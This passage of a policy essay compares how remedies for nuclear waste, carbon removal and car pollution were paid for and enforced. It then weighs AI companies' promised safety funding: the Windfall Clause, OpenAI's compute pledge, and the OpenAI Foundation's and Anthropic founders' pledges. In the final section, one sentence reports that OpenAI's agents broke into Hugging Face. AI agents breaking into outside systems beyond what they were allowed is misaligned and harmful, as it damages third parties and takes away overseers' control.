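The department applied for a licence in 2008. Two years later a new administration abandoned the project for policy rather than technical reasons, according to a congressional memo reproduced in Hill Heat's *Nuclear Spent Fuel Policy* (2026). The NRC's staff finished reviewing the site anyway, after a court order. The Congressional Research Service's *Civilian Nuclear Waste Disposal* (2018) reports their 2015 conclusion that the site would meet the safety standards once the government took further steps, such as securing land and water rights. About 300 objections filed by opponents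 remain unresolved.

The department's next plan was to open a repository somewhere else by 2048, fifty years late. Power companies and state regulators asked why customers should keep paying the fee. The department was supposed to check each year whether the fee was too high or too low, but it replied that the fund might end up anywhere between $2 trillion short and $4.9 trillion in surplus. In *National Association of Regulatory Utility Commissioners v. United States Department of Energy* (2013), the D.C. Circuit called this range useless and the 2048 date "pie in the sky". The court ordered the department to propose a fee of zero, and the department stopped collecting the fee in May 2014.

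The fund has continued to grow without the fee. The Department of Energy's *Nuclear Waste Fund (NWF) Annual Financial Report Summary* gives these totals:

| 1983 to September 2025 | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Received from power companies | 21.8 |
| Interest and other gains | 37.3 |
| Received from the government for military waste | 3.8 |
| Spent | 11.5 |
| Left | 51.4 |

In the last of those years, the fund gained $1.9 billion and the whole programme spent $22 million. The programme's work includes guarding and maintaining the empty Yucca Mountain site.

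Power companies have sued the government for the cost of storing fuel it had promised to take. Taxpayers had paid them $12.2 billion by September 2025, more than the programme has spent on disposal. The Department of Energy's *FY 2025 DOE Agency Financial Report* (2025) estimates they will have to pay another $38.6–44.3 billion. That estimate assumes Congress will change the law to allow a federal interim store, and the cost could grow if it doesn't.

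These damages come from a separate Treasury account, not from the waste fund or the department's budget, so the department loses no money when another year passes. The waste fund is held in government bonds, and the department cannot spend it without approval from Congress. Congress has approved no spending on licensing Yucca Mountain since 2010, and a fund twice as large would not have changed that.

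The country now has more than 99,000 tons of used fuel at 75 sites, about a quarter of which no longer have a working reactor. In 2026 six states agreed to discuss hosting "innovation campuses", which would make and recycle nuclear fuel and dispose of waste, but none has yet agreed to host one.

### Finland's repository

Finland began planning at about the same time. A company called Posiva has finished building a repository on the island of Olkiluoto, and on October 22, 2026 the government granted it an operating licence, the first in the world for a used-fuel repository. Posiva will seal the fuel in canisters of iron and copper and place them in tunnels 400 to 450 metres down.

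No fuel is underground yet. World Nuclear News' *Posiva given go-ahead to operate Finnish used fuel repository* (2026) reports that the Finnish regulator must still inspect the finished facility and Posiva has given no starting date. Finland has had delays too. Posiva applied in 2021 for a licence starting in March 2024, but the regulator's review took until August 2026. Posiva plans to bury up to 60 canisters a year once the repository is fully running, and to finish in the 2120s.

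The power companies have paid into a state fund since the late 1980s. Each company's payments, together with guarantees, must cover the future cost of dealing with the waste it has already produced. The fund is less than a tenth the size of the American one, but it covers only five reactors.

Finland differed from the United States more in who had to do the work and who could refuse it. The companies that own Finland's reactors also own the waste company Posiva, and Demokraatti's *Posivalle vihreää valoa* (2026) notes that they are responsible for its finances. They can't send the fuel abroad, because Finland banned that in the 1990s. American reactor owners transferred responsibility for disposal to the government when they paid the fee.

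Finnish law also gave the host municipality a veto that nobody could override. Posiva studied four places in detail, and in 2000 the council of Eurajoki, which includes Olkiluoto, voted to accept the repository. Eurajoki already had two reactors, the jobs and tax income that came with them, and used fuel in storage. Few places have as much reason to agree, so its consent doesn't show that other towns would accept one.

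Still, New Mexico offers some support for the same explanation. Since 1999 the American government has buried military plutonium waste in a salt bed near Carlsbad, a town whose leaders wanted the project. That waste is less radioactive than used fuel, but the government did open a deep repository there, while it failed to open one near Las Vegas.

### Carbon removal that climate plans count on

Carbon capture traps carbon dioxide at a chimney before it escapes. Carbon removal takes it back out of the air, which makes it possible to emit too much now and clean up afterwards.

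Anderson and Peters (2016) examined 76 scenarios that gave a likely chance of keeping global warming below 2°C. These allowed the world to emit another 600 to 1,200 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide before temperatures peaked, or 15 to 30 years of emissions at the rate then. But many of them assumed that people would later remove about as much carbon dioxide as this remaining budget, which roughly doubles what the world can emit.

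Most of the carbon dioxide removal was to come from growing crops, burning them for energy and storing the resulting carbon dioxide underground. The crops would typically have needed land one to two times the area of India. Only one large demonstration plant existed in 2016, yet many scenarios had the method in wide use by 2030.

Anderson and Peters blame the way the models treat future costs. Suppose that removing a tonne of carbon dioxide will cost $200 in fifty years. A model that discounts future costs by 5% a year counts this as about $17 today. Because the model also assumes that the removal is certain to work, it selects the removal over a $50 measure that avoids a tonne of emissions now. Anderson and Peters support research on removal, but they want governments to cut emissions as if removal will never work on a large scale.

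In a 2016 letter, *The promise of negative emissions*, Lackner and several co-signers objected that they knew of no evidence that faith in carbon removal had delayed anything. They argued that countries fail to cut emissions because each would rather let the others pay, and would do so even if nobody had thought of removal. They compared removal to a life preserver, which is worth throwing even if it may not save a drowning person.

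Anderson and Peters replied that scenarios without removal involve burning far less fossil fuel. They also adapted the comparison, saying that people were letting someone jump into a torrent because a device nobody had developed might save that person. Geoengineering Monitor's *Responses to: The Trouble with Negative Emissions* (2016) reproduces the exchange.

Their reply shows that removal changes what the models recommend, but not that any government would have cut more without it. Governments were missing their targets long before most politicians had heard of removal. In a 2017 experiment, Victoria Campbell-Arvai and colleagues found that people who read about removal tended to see climate change as less of a threat, which in turn lowered their support for cutting emissions. This suggests an effect on individuals, but falls far short of proving that removal delayed national policy. The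 danger Anderson and Peters describe exists whether or not removal caused delay. If the world follows a scenario that includes removal and the removal fails, it will be hotter than planned.

Very little of the removal exists. In 2024 an international group of researchers estimated that people remove about 2 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, almost all of it by planting and managing forests. Newer methods, including filtering carbon dioxide from the air with machines and burning plants and storing the carbon dioxide released, removed 1.3 million tonnes a year, about as much as the world emits in a quarter of an hour. The UN's climate panel reported in 2022 that scenarios for limiting warming to 1.5°C with little or no overshoot used 30 to 780 billion tonnes of removal this century from burning plants with storage alone. At the rate estimated in 2024, the newer methods combined would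 take 23,000 years to reach the lowest of those figures. They could grow very quickly, as solar power did, but solar panels produce electricity that people want to buy, and hardly anyone is required to pay for removal. In 2024 Microsoft bought more than half of the long-lasting removal sold.

Capture at the source is further along, at roughly 50 million tonnes a year in 2024, or about ten hours of global emissions. Western Australia's Gorgon gas field is a fairly clear example of a project approved on the promise of a remedy. The state allowed Chevron and its partners to develop the field if they buried at least 80% of the carbon dioxide that came up with the gas. They began exporting gas in March 2016, but technical problems delayed the burial of carbon dioxide until August 2019. Over the first five years they missed the target by about 5 million tonnes. Chevron agreed to buy carbon credits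 to make up the difference, and the plant kept running.

### Cars that had to be cleaner by 1975

Congress tried a harsher approach in the Clean Air Act of 1970, which required new cars to emit 90% less carbon monoxide and unburnt fuel (hydrocarbons) by the 1975 models, and 90% less nitrogen oxides by the 1976 models. Edmund Muskie, the senator behind the bill, said the limits were based on what people's health required, not on what the industry said it could do. A company could be fined up to $10,000 for each car it sold that didn't meet the limits, when a typical new car cost less than $4,000. Lawyers call this kind of law technology-forcing because it requires a result that no product on the market can yet achieve.

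Carmakers said they couldn't comply with the law, and Lee Iacocca of Ford warned that it could stop car production altogether. Congress had some reason to doubt them. In the early 1960s the companies had told California that they couldn't fit exhaust controls before the 1967 models. In 1964 the state approved four devices from outside suppliers, and the companies then found that they could fit controls of their own design to the 1966 models. The government had also accused them of conspiring to hold back pollution controls, in a case they settled in 1969 without admitting guilt.

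The most promising device was the catalytic converter, which the engineer Eugene Houdry had developed for cars in the 1950s. Exhaust gas flows over a surface coated with metals such as platinum, where carbon monoxide and unburnt fuel react with oxygen to form carbon dioxide and water. Refiners added lead to petrol to make engines run smoothly, but lead coats the metal and ruins it. Regulators therefore ordered larger petrol stations to sell unleaded petrol from July 1974, which no carmaker could have arranged alone.

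The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could postpone each deadline by a year. It refused in 1972, but the D.C. Circuit made it reconsider. The judges thought that wrongly shutting down carmakers would do more harm than an extra year of dirtier cars. In 1973 the EPA granted the postponement and set interim limits for 1975. Congress and the EPA granted more delays over the next few years. Congress changed the law in 1977, when the companies were about to start making 1978 models that would have violated it.

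| Pollutant | Limit and deadline for the 90% cut | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Hydrocarbons | 0.41 grams per mile by 1975 | The limit took effect in 1980 |
| Carbon monoxide | 3.4 grams per mile by 1975 | The limit took effect in 1981, with waivers for some models |
| Nitrogen oxides | 0.4 grams per mile by 1976 | Congress settled for 1.0 gram in 1981, and 0.4 began to apply in 1994 |

The carmakers were right that they couldn't meet the original dates across their whole range, but they could do far more than they said, as Congress had believed. The interim limits were strict enough that most American cars had converters from the 1975 models on. Honda met the original 1975 limits for carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons with a redesigned engine and no converter, which made it harder for its rivals to call the limits impossible. According to the EPA, new cars now emit about 99% less of the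 common pollutants than 1970 models did. Unleaded petrol also helped lower the amount of lead in children's blood, which has probably done as much good as the converter itself.

### What separated the cases

| | Was the remedy technically close? | Who had to provide it? | Would the activity stop without it? | Who could block it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American used fuel | Yes | The federal government | No | Nevada, Congress and the president |
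| Finnish used fuel | Yes | The reactor owners | Not at once, but a reactor needs adequate waste plans to get a licence | The municipality, which agreed |
| Carbon removal | Only on a small scale | Nobody in particular | No | People near the crops, pipelines and storage sites |
| Cleaner cars | Yes | The carmakers | By law yes, though Congress and the EPA kept granting more time | Nobody locally |

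For cars, it mattered a great deal how close the remedy was to being ready. A law can push engineers to make a working device cheaper and tougher in five years, but it can't make them discover something on schedule. AI companies that rely on AI to align its successors have methods that work on today's models, but no prototype for systems far more capable than people. How close the remedy was doesn't explain why Finland and the United States had different results, though, because both countries had a workable design.

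The threat of a shutdown wasn't very credible even for carmakers, because they employed too many people for Congress to carry it out. It worked because Congress and the EPA postponed the deadlines but kept limits that the companies couldn't meet with their old engines. The NRC postponed its deadline without asking for anything in return.

A threat also has to fall on someone who can provide the remedy. Since 1976 California has banned new nuclear plants until the federal government approves a way to dispose of spent fuel permanently. The ban has kept new reactors out of the state but has not led to a repository, because the companies it stops have no power to open one. By contrast, carmakers could put catalytic converters on their own cars, and Finnish reactor owners could dig their own disposal tunnels once Eurajoki had agreed.

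The cases also differ in how long people can safely wait. Used fuel can stay in a cask for decades, so the United States could miss its 1998 deadline by a generation and still bury all of it later. Carbon dioxide warms the planet as soon as it enters the air, and removing it in 2080 won't restore what the warming has destroyed by then.

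## What have AI companies promised from future wealth, and what have they paid?

American law requires nuclear reactor owners to save for dismantling while their reactors still earn money. AI companies have no similar obligation, so safety work that depends on the industry's future wealth rests on voluntary promises. For example, the OpenAI Foundation, the charity that controls OpenAI, has committed $25 billion to curing diseases and preparing society for the dangers of AI. It gave away about $41 million in 2025. At the end of that year, it held a stake in the company worth about $167 billion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026).

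| Promise | Who holds the money? | When is it due? | Who can enforce it? | What has anyone paid? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall Clause, a proposed contract to donate part of extreme profits | The company | When its yearly profit passes 0.1% of world output | The charity that signs the contract | Nothing, as no leading AI company has publicly signed one |
| OpenAI's 2023 pledge of computing power for alignment | The company | By July 2027 | Probably nobody outside the company | Far less than 20% in the first year, according to people who knew the team |
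| OpenAI Foundation's $25 billion | The Foundation, almost entirely as a stake in OpenAI | No date | State attorneys general oversee the charity, but the pledge is not a debt | Several hundred million dollars in 2026, across all its programmes |
| Anthropic founders' pledge of 80% of their wealth | The founders, mostly as Anthropic shares | No date | Probably nobody, until they hand over the shares | Unclear |

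### A share of extreme profits

O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020), in *The Windfall Clause*, designed a contract for AI companies to sign before they become rich. A company that signs agrees to donate part of its profits if they ever become enormous compared with the world economy. The rate rises in steps, as income tax does in many countries:

| Part of the yearly profit, measured against world output | Share of that part the company donates |
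|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Nothing |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

These rates are an illustration rather than a firm proposal. O'Keefe and colleagues apply them to a company that earns $5 trillion in 2060, when world output might be $268 trillion. The company owes nothing on its first $268 billion, 1% of the next $2,412 billion and 20% of the remaining $2,320 billion:

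payment = $0 + $24 billion + $464 billion = $488 billion

That is just under 10% of its profit. Each rate applies only to the profit within its own step, so the company always keeps more if it earns more. The 1% step would get a company used to paying while the sums were still small, and those payments would help show a court that the company meant to be bound.

The steps also mean the money would come very late. World output is now roughly $120 trillion, so a company would owe nothing until its yearly profit passed about $120 billion, and the 20% rate would begin at about $1.2 trillion. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI's revenue, before costs, was running at about $50 billion a year in November 2026. When O'Keefe and colleagues wrote, Saudi Aramco was the only company that earned enough to owe anything. An AI company making more than a trillion dollars in profit would probably have systems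 that could do much of the world's work, and people would need safeguards for those systems well before the first large payment.

O'Keefe and colleagues intended the clause mainly to support people who lose their jobs to AI, reduce inequality and keep societies stable during rapid economic change, rather than to pay for safeguards. A shorter conference version, *The Windfall Clause* (2019), would give particular attention to reducing harm from the AI that earned the windfall. Both versions leave open exactly which causes the money would fund, so a company could include safety research in its contract.

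Company directors have to act in the company's interest, which makes it less than obvious that they may promise away hundreds of billions of dollars. O'Keefe and colleagues think they may under the law of Delaware, the legal home of many large American companies. Courts there usually defer to directors about donations if the amount is reasonable, and take the tax rules as a guide, which let a company deduct donations of up to 10% of its taxable income. A windfall payment could exceed that. But O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a court should consider what the promise was expected to cost on the day the company made it. Suppose a company has a 1% chance of owing $488 billion every year from 2060 onwards. If it discounts future costs by 10% a year, those payments are worth $64.9 billion today:

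expected cost = 1% × $64.9 billion = $649 million

This is about 60% more than the largest American corporate donor gave in cash in 2015. They compare the clause with the share options that Facebook granted Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, which later earned him $5.3 billion before tax. That sum would have been absurd pay for the head of a company recently valued at $100 million, but nobody knew in 2005 what the options would be worth.

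The same reasoning explains why a company should sign early. If the chance of a windfall rose to 20%, the expected cost would be $13 billion, and directors would find the promise much harder to justify. O'Keefe and colleagues expected companies to become less willing to sign as a windfall came closer.

They also expected companies to try to avoid paying after they signed. A company might move its profits to a subsidiary, so the contract should cover the whole group. It might pay the money to shareholders first, but that would be illegal if the donation was already a binding debt. Or it might sell its AI to a company that hadn't signed, but the sale price would then count as profit.

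These are good answers, but a company could also avoid paying by not making much profit. If it spends nearly all its revenue on chips and training, it could become extremely powerful without reporting a windfall. O'Keefe and colleagues recognise that companies might spend money just to keep profits down. One of their alternatives is to base payments on the company's market value, which managers can't easily push down without angering shareholders. The company might then owe money in a year when it made no profit.

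The charity due to receive the money would be a party to the contract, so it could sue. But once the 20% rate applied, it would be suing a company that earned more each year than most countries produce.

### Whether companies would want to sign

A windfall clause might make AI safer before anyone pays, because it makes losing a race less costly. Suppose two companies are racing for a prize of 100. A company that takes care has a 50% chance of winning. If it cuts corners, there is a 20% chance of a disaster that leaves everyone with nothing, but otherwise it wins 70% of the time. Without a clause, its expected gains are:

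take care: 0.5 × 100 = 50

cut corners: 0.8 × 0.7 × 100 = 56

Now suppose both companies have agreed to donate half the prize, and each values a donated dollar half as much as a dollar of its own, whichever company gives it. The donation is worth 25 to each of them:

take care: 0.5 × 50 + 25 = 50

cut corners: 0.8 × (0.7 × 50 + 25) = 48

Taking care is now the better choice, because a disaster would destroy something that even the loser values. But if a company doesn't care about the good causes, the clause only makes its prize smaller, and the company still does better by cutting corners.

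*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds such a clause to a more detailed model of an AI race. In this model, companies gain from joining under a wide range of conditions, and they join more often when the competition is more dangerous. They also rarely want to withdraw after learning how capable their rivals are, which is encouraging because a company that finds itself ahead might seem to have the most to gain from leaving.

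These results come from a model, and leading AI companies have not signed the clause in the six years they could have. The model may overstate how much they would gain from joining, or the companies may doubt that rivals would keep the promise. Bova and colleagues say a clause must overcome that doubt to work.

### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

In 2023, OpenAI pledged computing power to its Superalignment team. The company had already secured that computing power and could have started delivering it the same week, so the pledge did not depend on future profits.

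It promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Many people took this to mean a fifth of everything OpenAI had, but the words refer only to what it had secured by July 2023. They also don't specify how to spread it over the four years. Suppose the company had 100 units of computing capacity at the start, and tripled its capacity every year. Over four years it would have 100 + 300 + 900 + 2,700 = 4,000 units of yearly capacity to use:

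| What the pledge might mean | Units for alignment over four years | Share of OpenAI's total |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of all capacity, including later additions | 800 | 20% |
| 20% of the 2023 capacity, every year | 80 | 2% |
| 5% of the 2023 capacity, every year | 20 | 0.5% |

The team never learned which meaning was right. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, quotes a source who said that even 1% or 2% a year for three years, with the rest in the fourth, would have fitted the promise's wording.

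Six people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never received anything close to 20%, however the pledge was interpreted. Managers gave it a much smaller amount from the company's ordinary budget, which they reset every quarter, and routinely refused its requests for more. The team published its weak-to-strong experiments, but one source said the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, less than a year after announcing it.

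Kahn's sources were anonymous, but Leike said publicly when he resigned that his team had sometimes struggled for computing power. Some of the sources feared losing their OpenAI shares if they spoke openly. Departing employees had to sign agreements that let the company take back shares they had already earned if they criticised it. Altman said OpenAI had never used this power and would change the agreements. Even so, the people best able to check whether the company was keeping its promise had a financial reason to stay quiet.

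OpenAI gave American senators a different account in mid-2024, telling them that the commitment had always covered safety work across the company and that it was still honouring it. The 2023 announcement partly supports this, because it said that many teams would contribute. But it also said the computing power was for aligning superintelligence, which is much narrower than safety in general. The pledge becomes far easier to meet if OpenAI may also count routine testing of its products. In its reply to the senators, OpenAI did not say how much computing power it had used.

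On the loosest reading, OpenAI still has until July 2027 to provide the promised computing capacity. By then, a fifth of its 2023 capacity will probably be a small part of what it owns, so waiting would make the promise easier to keep. Kahn's sources also say that when Sutskever left, the team lost its only member with enough influence to argue for its share.

### What the OpenAI Foundation owns and gives

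In 2019, OpenAI capped what its investors could earn and promised anything above the cap to its nonprofit parent. The cap for the first investors was 100 times their money. O'Keefe and colleagues cited this as a precedent for their clause. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it replaced the cap with ordinary shares and gave the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, a stake of about 26%. The stake immediately made the foundation rich on paper, but if OpenAI's profits become extraordinary, the foundation will probably receive less than it would have under the cap.

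The Foundation began 2025 with about $14 million and ended it with $140.2 billion in shares and another $26.8 billion in rights to shares. These figures, and the $41 million in grants, come from a tax filing that The New York Times obtained, as quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). Of the grant money, $40.5 million went to 208 community organisations in December, according to the OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund*. That leaves about half a million dollars for everything else, so the Foundation gave almost nothing to AI safety in 2025.

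It had owned its stake for just two months by then, so 2026 is a fairer test. In March its chair, Bret Taylor, in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, set a goal of at least $1 billion over the next year. By early December it had approved $1 billion in eight months and paid out several hundred million, according to IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026). The main grants it has announced are:

| Purpose of the 2026 grants | Amount | Is it AI safety? |
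|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease | $100 million | No |
| Public data for medical research | More than $125 million | No |
| AI's effects on jobs and the economy | $250 million | No |
| Community organisations, in two rounds | $59.5 million | No |
| AI resilience | More than $130 million | Partly |

Most of these figures come from the Foundation's own publications, including *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) and *Supporting Communities* (2026). *Supporting Communities* lists 163 groups that share $50 million. The $250 million figure comes from the Sources interview *OpenAI's quiet co-founder steps out*, which the Lifeboat Foundation reposted.

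AI resilience is the only programme here that includes making AI systems themselves safe. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, Wojciech Zaremba lists its four parts as preventing engineered pandemics, protecting critical computer systems, AI model safety, and AI's effects on young people. He gives no separate amount for model safety. An equal share of the $130 million would be about $33 million, or 3% of what the Foundation approved, and the full amount would be 13%. The Foundation may have approved more since Zaremba wrote in June, but on these numbers most of its new money has gone to work other than model safety.

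The $25 billion commitment is similarly vague. It covers resilience and curing diseases, with no fixed division between them, and Zaremba says only that the Foundation will spend it "in the years ahead". At $1 billion a year, spending it would take 25 years even if every grant counted towards the total, and grants for jobs and community groups don't appear to.

Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, writes that its early team thought a good outcome depended mainly on solving alignment. He now sees alignment as one part of the problem. He argues that "no general purpose technology ever made itself safe" and compares AI to fire and electricity, which became safer through fire departments, building codes and independent testing laboratories. That is a good argument for paying outsiders, though OpenAI's own plan for alignment relies heavily on AI.

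The OpenAI Foundation isn't legally a private foundation, so it doesn't have to follow the rule that American private foundations generally pay out about 5% of their assets each year. At that rate it would owe more than $8 billion a year. It has fair reasons to start slowly. Shares in an unlisted company are hard to sell in large amounts, and in August the foundation was still hiring for more than 20 posts, including someone to run grant operations. A charity that spent $8 billion in its first year would probably waste much of it.

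Still, nobody can make the charity pay its grants sooner. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who reviewed the restructuring before it went ahead, can act against a charity that misuses its assets, but an announcement of future grants gives them little to enforce.

The Foundation's control of OpenAI could matter more for safety than its grants, since it could insist that the company delay a dangerous model. The OpenAI Foundation describes itself as a separate organisation that operates independently, and it announced that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano joined its board in September. But if a delay reduced OpenAI's value by 1%, the Foundation would lose about $1.7 billion, more than it planned to give away in a year. A charity with more diverse investments would find it easier to insist on a delay.

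### Pledges that rise and fall with AI shares

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that all the company's co-founders had pledged to donate 80% of their wealth. He added that staff had pledged shares worth billions of dollars, which the company would match. Anthropic once offered in its job advertisements to add three shares for every one an employee donated, for up to half of the employee's shares. An early employee with 100 shares could therefore give 50 and have the charity receive 200. The company later advertised a one-for-one match on up to a quarter of an employee's shares.

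If the founders together own about a tenth of Anthropic, as a LessWrong post estimates, their stake was worth roughly $97 billion at the $965 billion valuation Lewars cites, and their pledge would come to about $77 billion. Amodei presented the pledge as a response to the inequality AI may cause, and did not say how much would go to safety or when. Many of the founders and early staff have long cared about AI risk, so safety may well get a good share, but the pledge doesn't guarantee it.

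A pledge becomes much more secure when the donor hands over the shares. Many wealthy Americans do this through a donor-advised fund, an account at a charity from which they recommend grants. They can't take the shares back, though the law sets no deadline for the money to reach a working charity.

How soon these people can give depends largely on when Anthropic and OpenAI go public. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, four or five times what the Gates Foundation spends (Stan, 2026, *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*). His projection covers all causes and assumes that both companies complete their planned listings. Even a small part of that money would transform safety funding. Two per cent would be $800 million a year, eight times Ord's estimate of what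 the world spent on reducing existential risk in 2020.

AI shares then fell. An index of chip companies lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026). OpenAI's revenue had also not grown for two months, and its quarterly results were nearly 20% below its projections, EconoTimes reports.

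A fall in company values would affect some of these promises more than others. The OpenAI Foundation's stake would have to lose 85% of its end-of-2025 value before it was worth less than $25 billion. The Anthropic founders promised a percentage, so a 25% fall in the company's value would reduce their pledge by 25%, or about $19 billion in the example above. A 25% fall in share prices would reduce Berger's $40 billion to about $30 billion if giving fell in proportion.

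A postponed listing could do more harm than a lower price. If shareholders have to wait another two years to sell, a safety group that needs to hire in 2027 gets nothing from them that year, however rich they eventually become. The fall also came while AI was still advancing quickly, which is the worst combination for a plan to pay for safety by holding AI shares.

### Who pays the investigators

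After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the company brought in two outside groups to investigate. One was Redwood Research, which is funded by a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. Coefficient's main donor, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, was also an early investor in Anthropic, one of OpenAI's closest rivals. Stan argues that independent scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on what those companies are worth. Moskovitz's investment doesn't show that Redwood's findings were biased, but most people willing and able to fund such work have a stake in the industry.

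The OpenAI Foundation could make this dependence more direct. Zaremba wants it to support independent institutions that evaluate the safety of AI models, presumably including OpenAI's. OpenAI is already giving some evaluators access. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, and its protocols cover conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and disputes. Altman had promised outside researchers access like an employee's, but *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (Huo, 2026) says the pilot looks much more restrictive.

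Industry funding doesn't always prevent work that is inconvenient for the funder. OpenAI helped fund O'Keefe and colleagues' report, which proposed that companies like it give away part of their profits. But that proposal did OpenAI no harm at the time, whereas an evaluator's unfavorable report could delay a product.

Funders can reduce the pressure by paying several years in advance. Suppose an evaluator spends $10 million a year and gets $6 million of it from the OpenAI Foundation, which renews the grant annually. A damaging report about OpenAI could cost the evaluator more than half its budget within months. If the Foundation instead paid $18 million in advance for three years, with no say over what the evaluator published, the evaluator could report its findings without risking that money. It would still have to consider its funding for the fourth year, so it would also need funders who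 own no AI shares.
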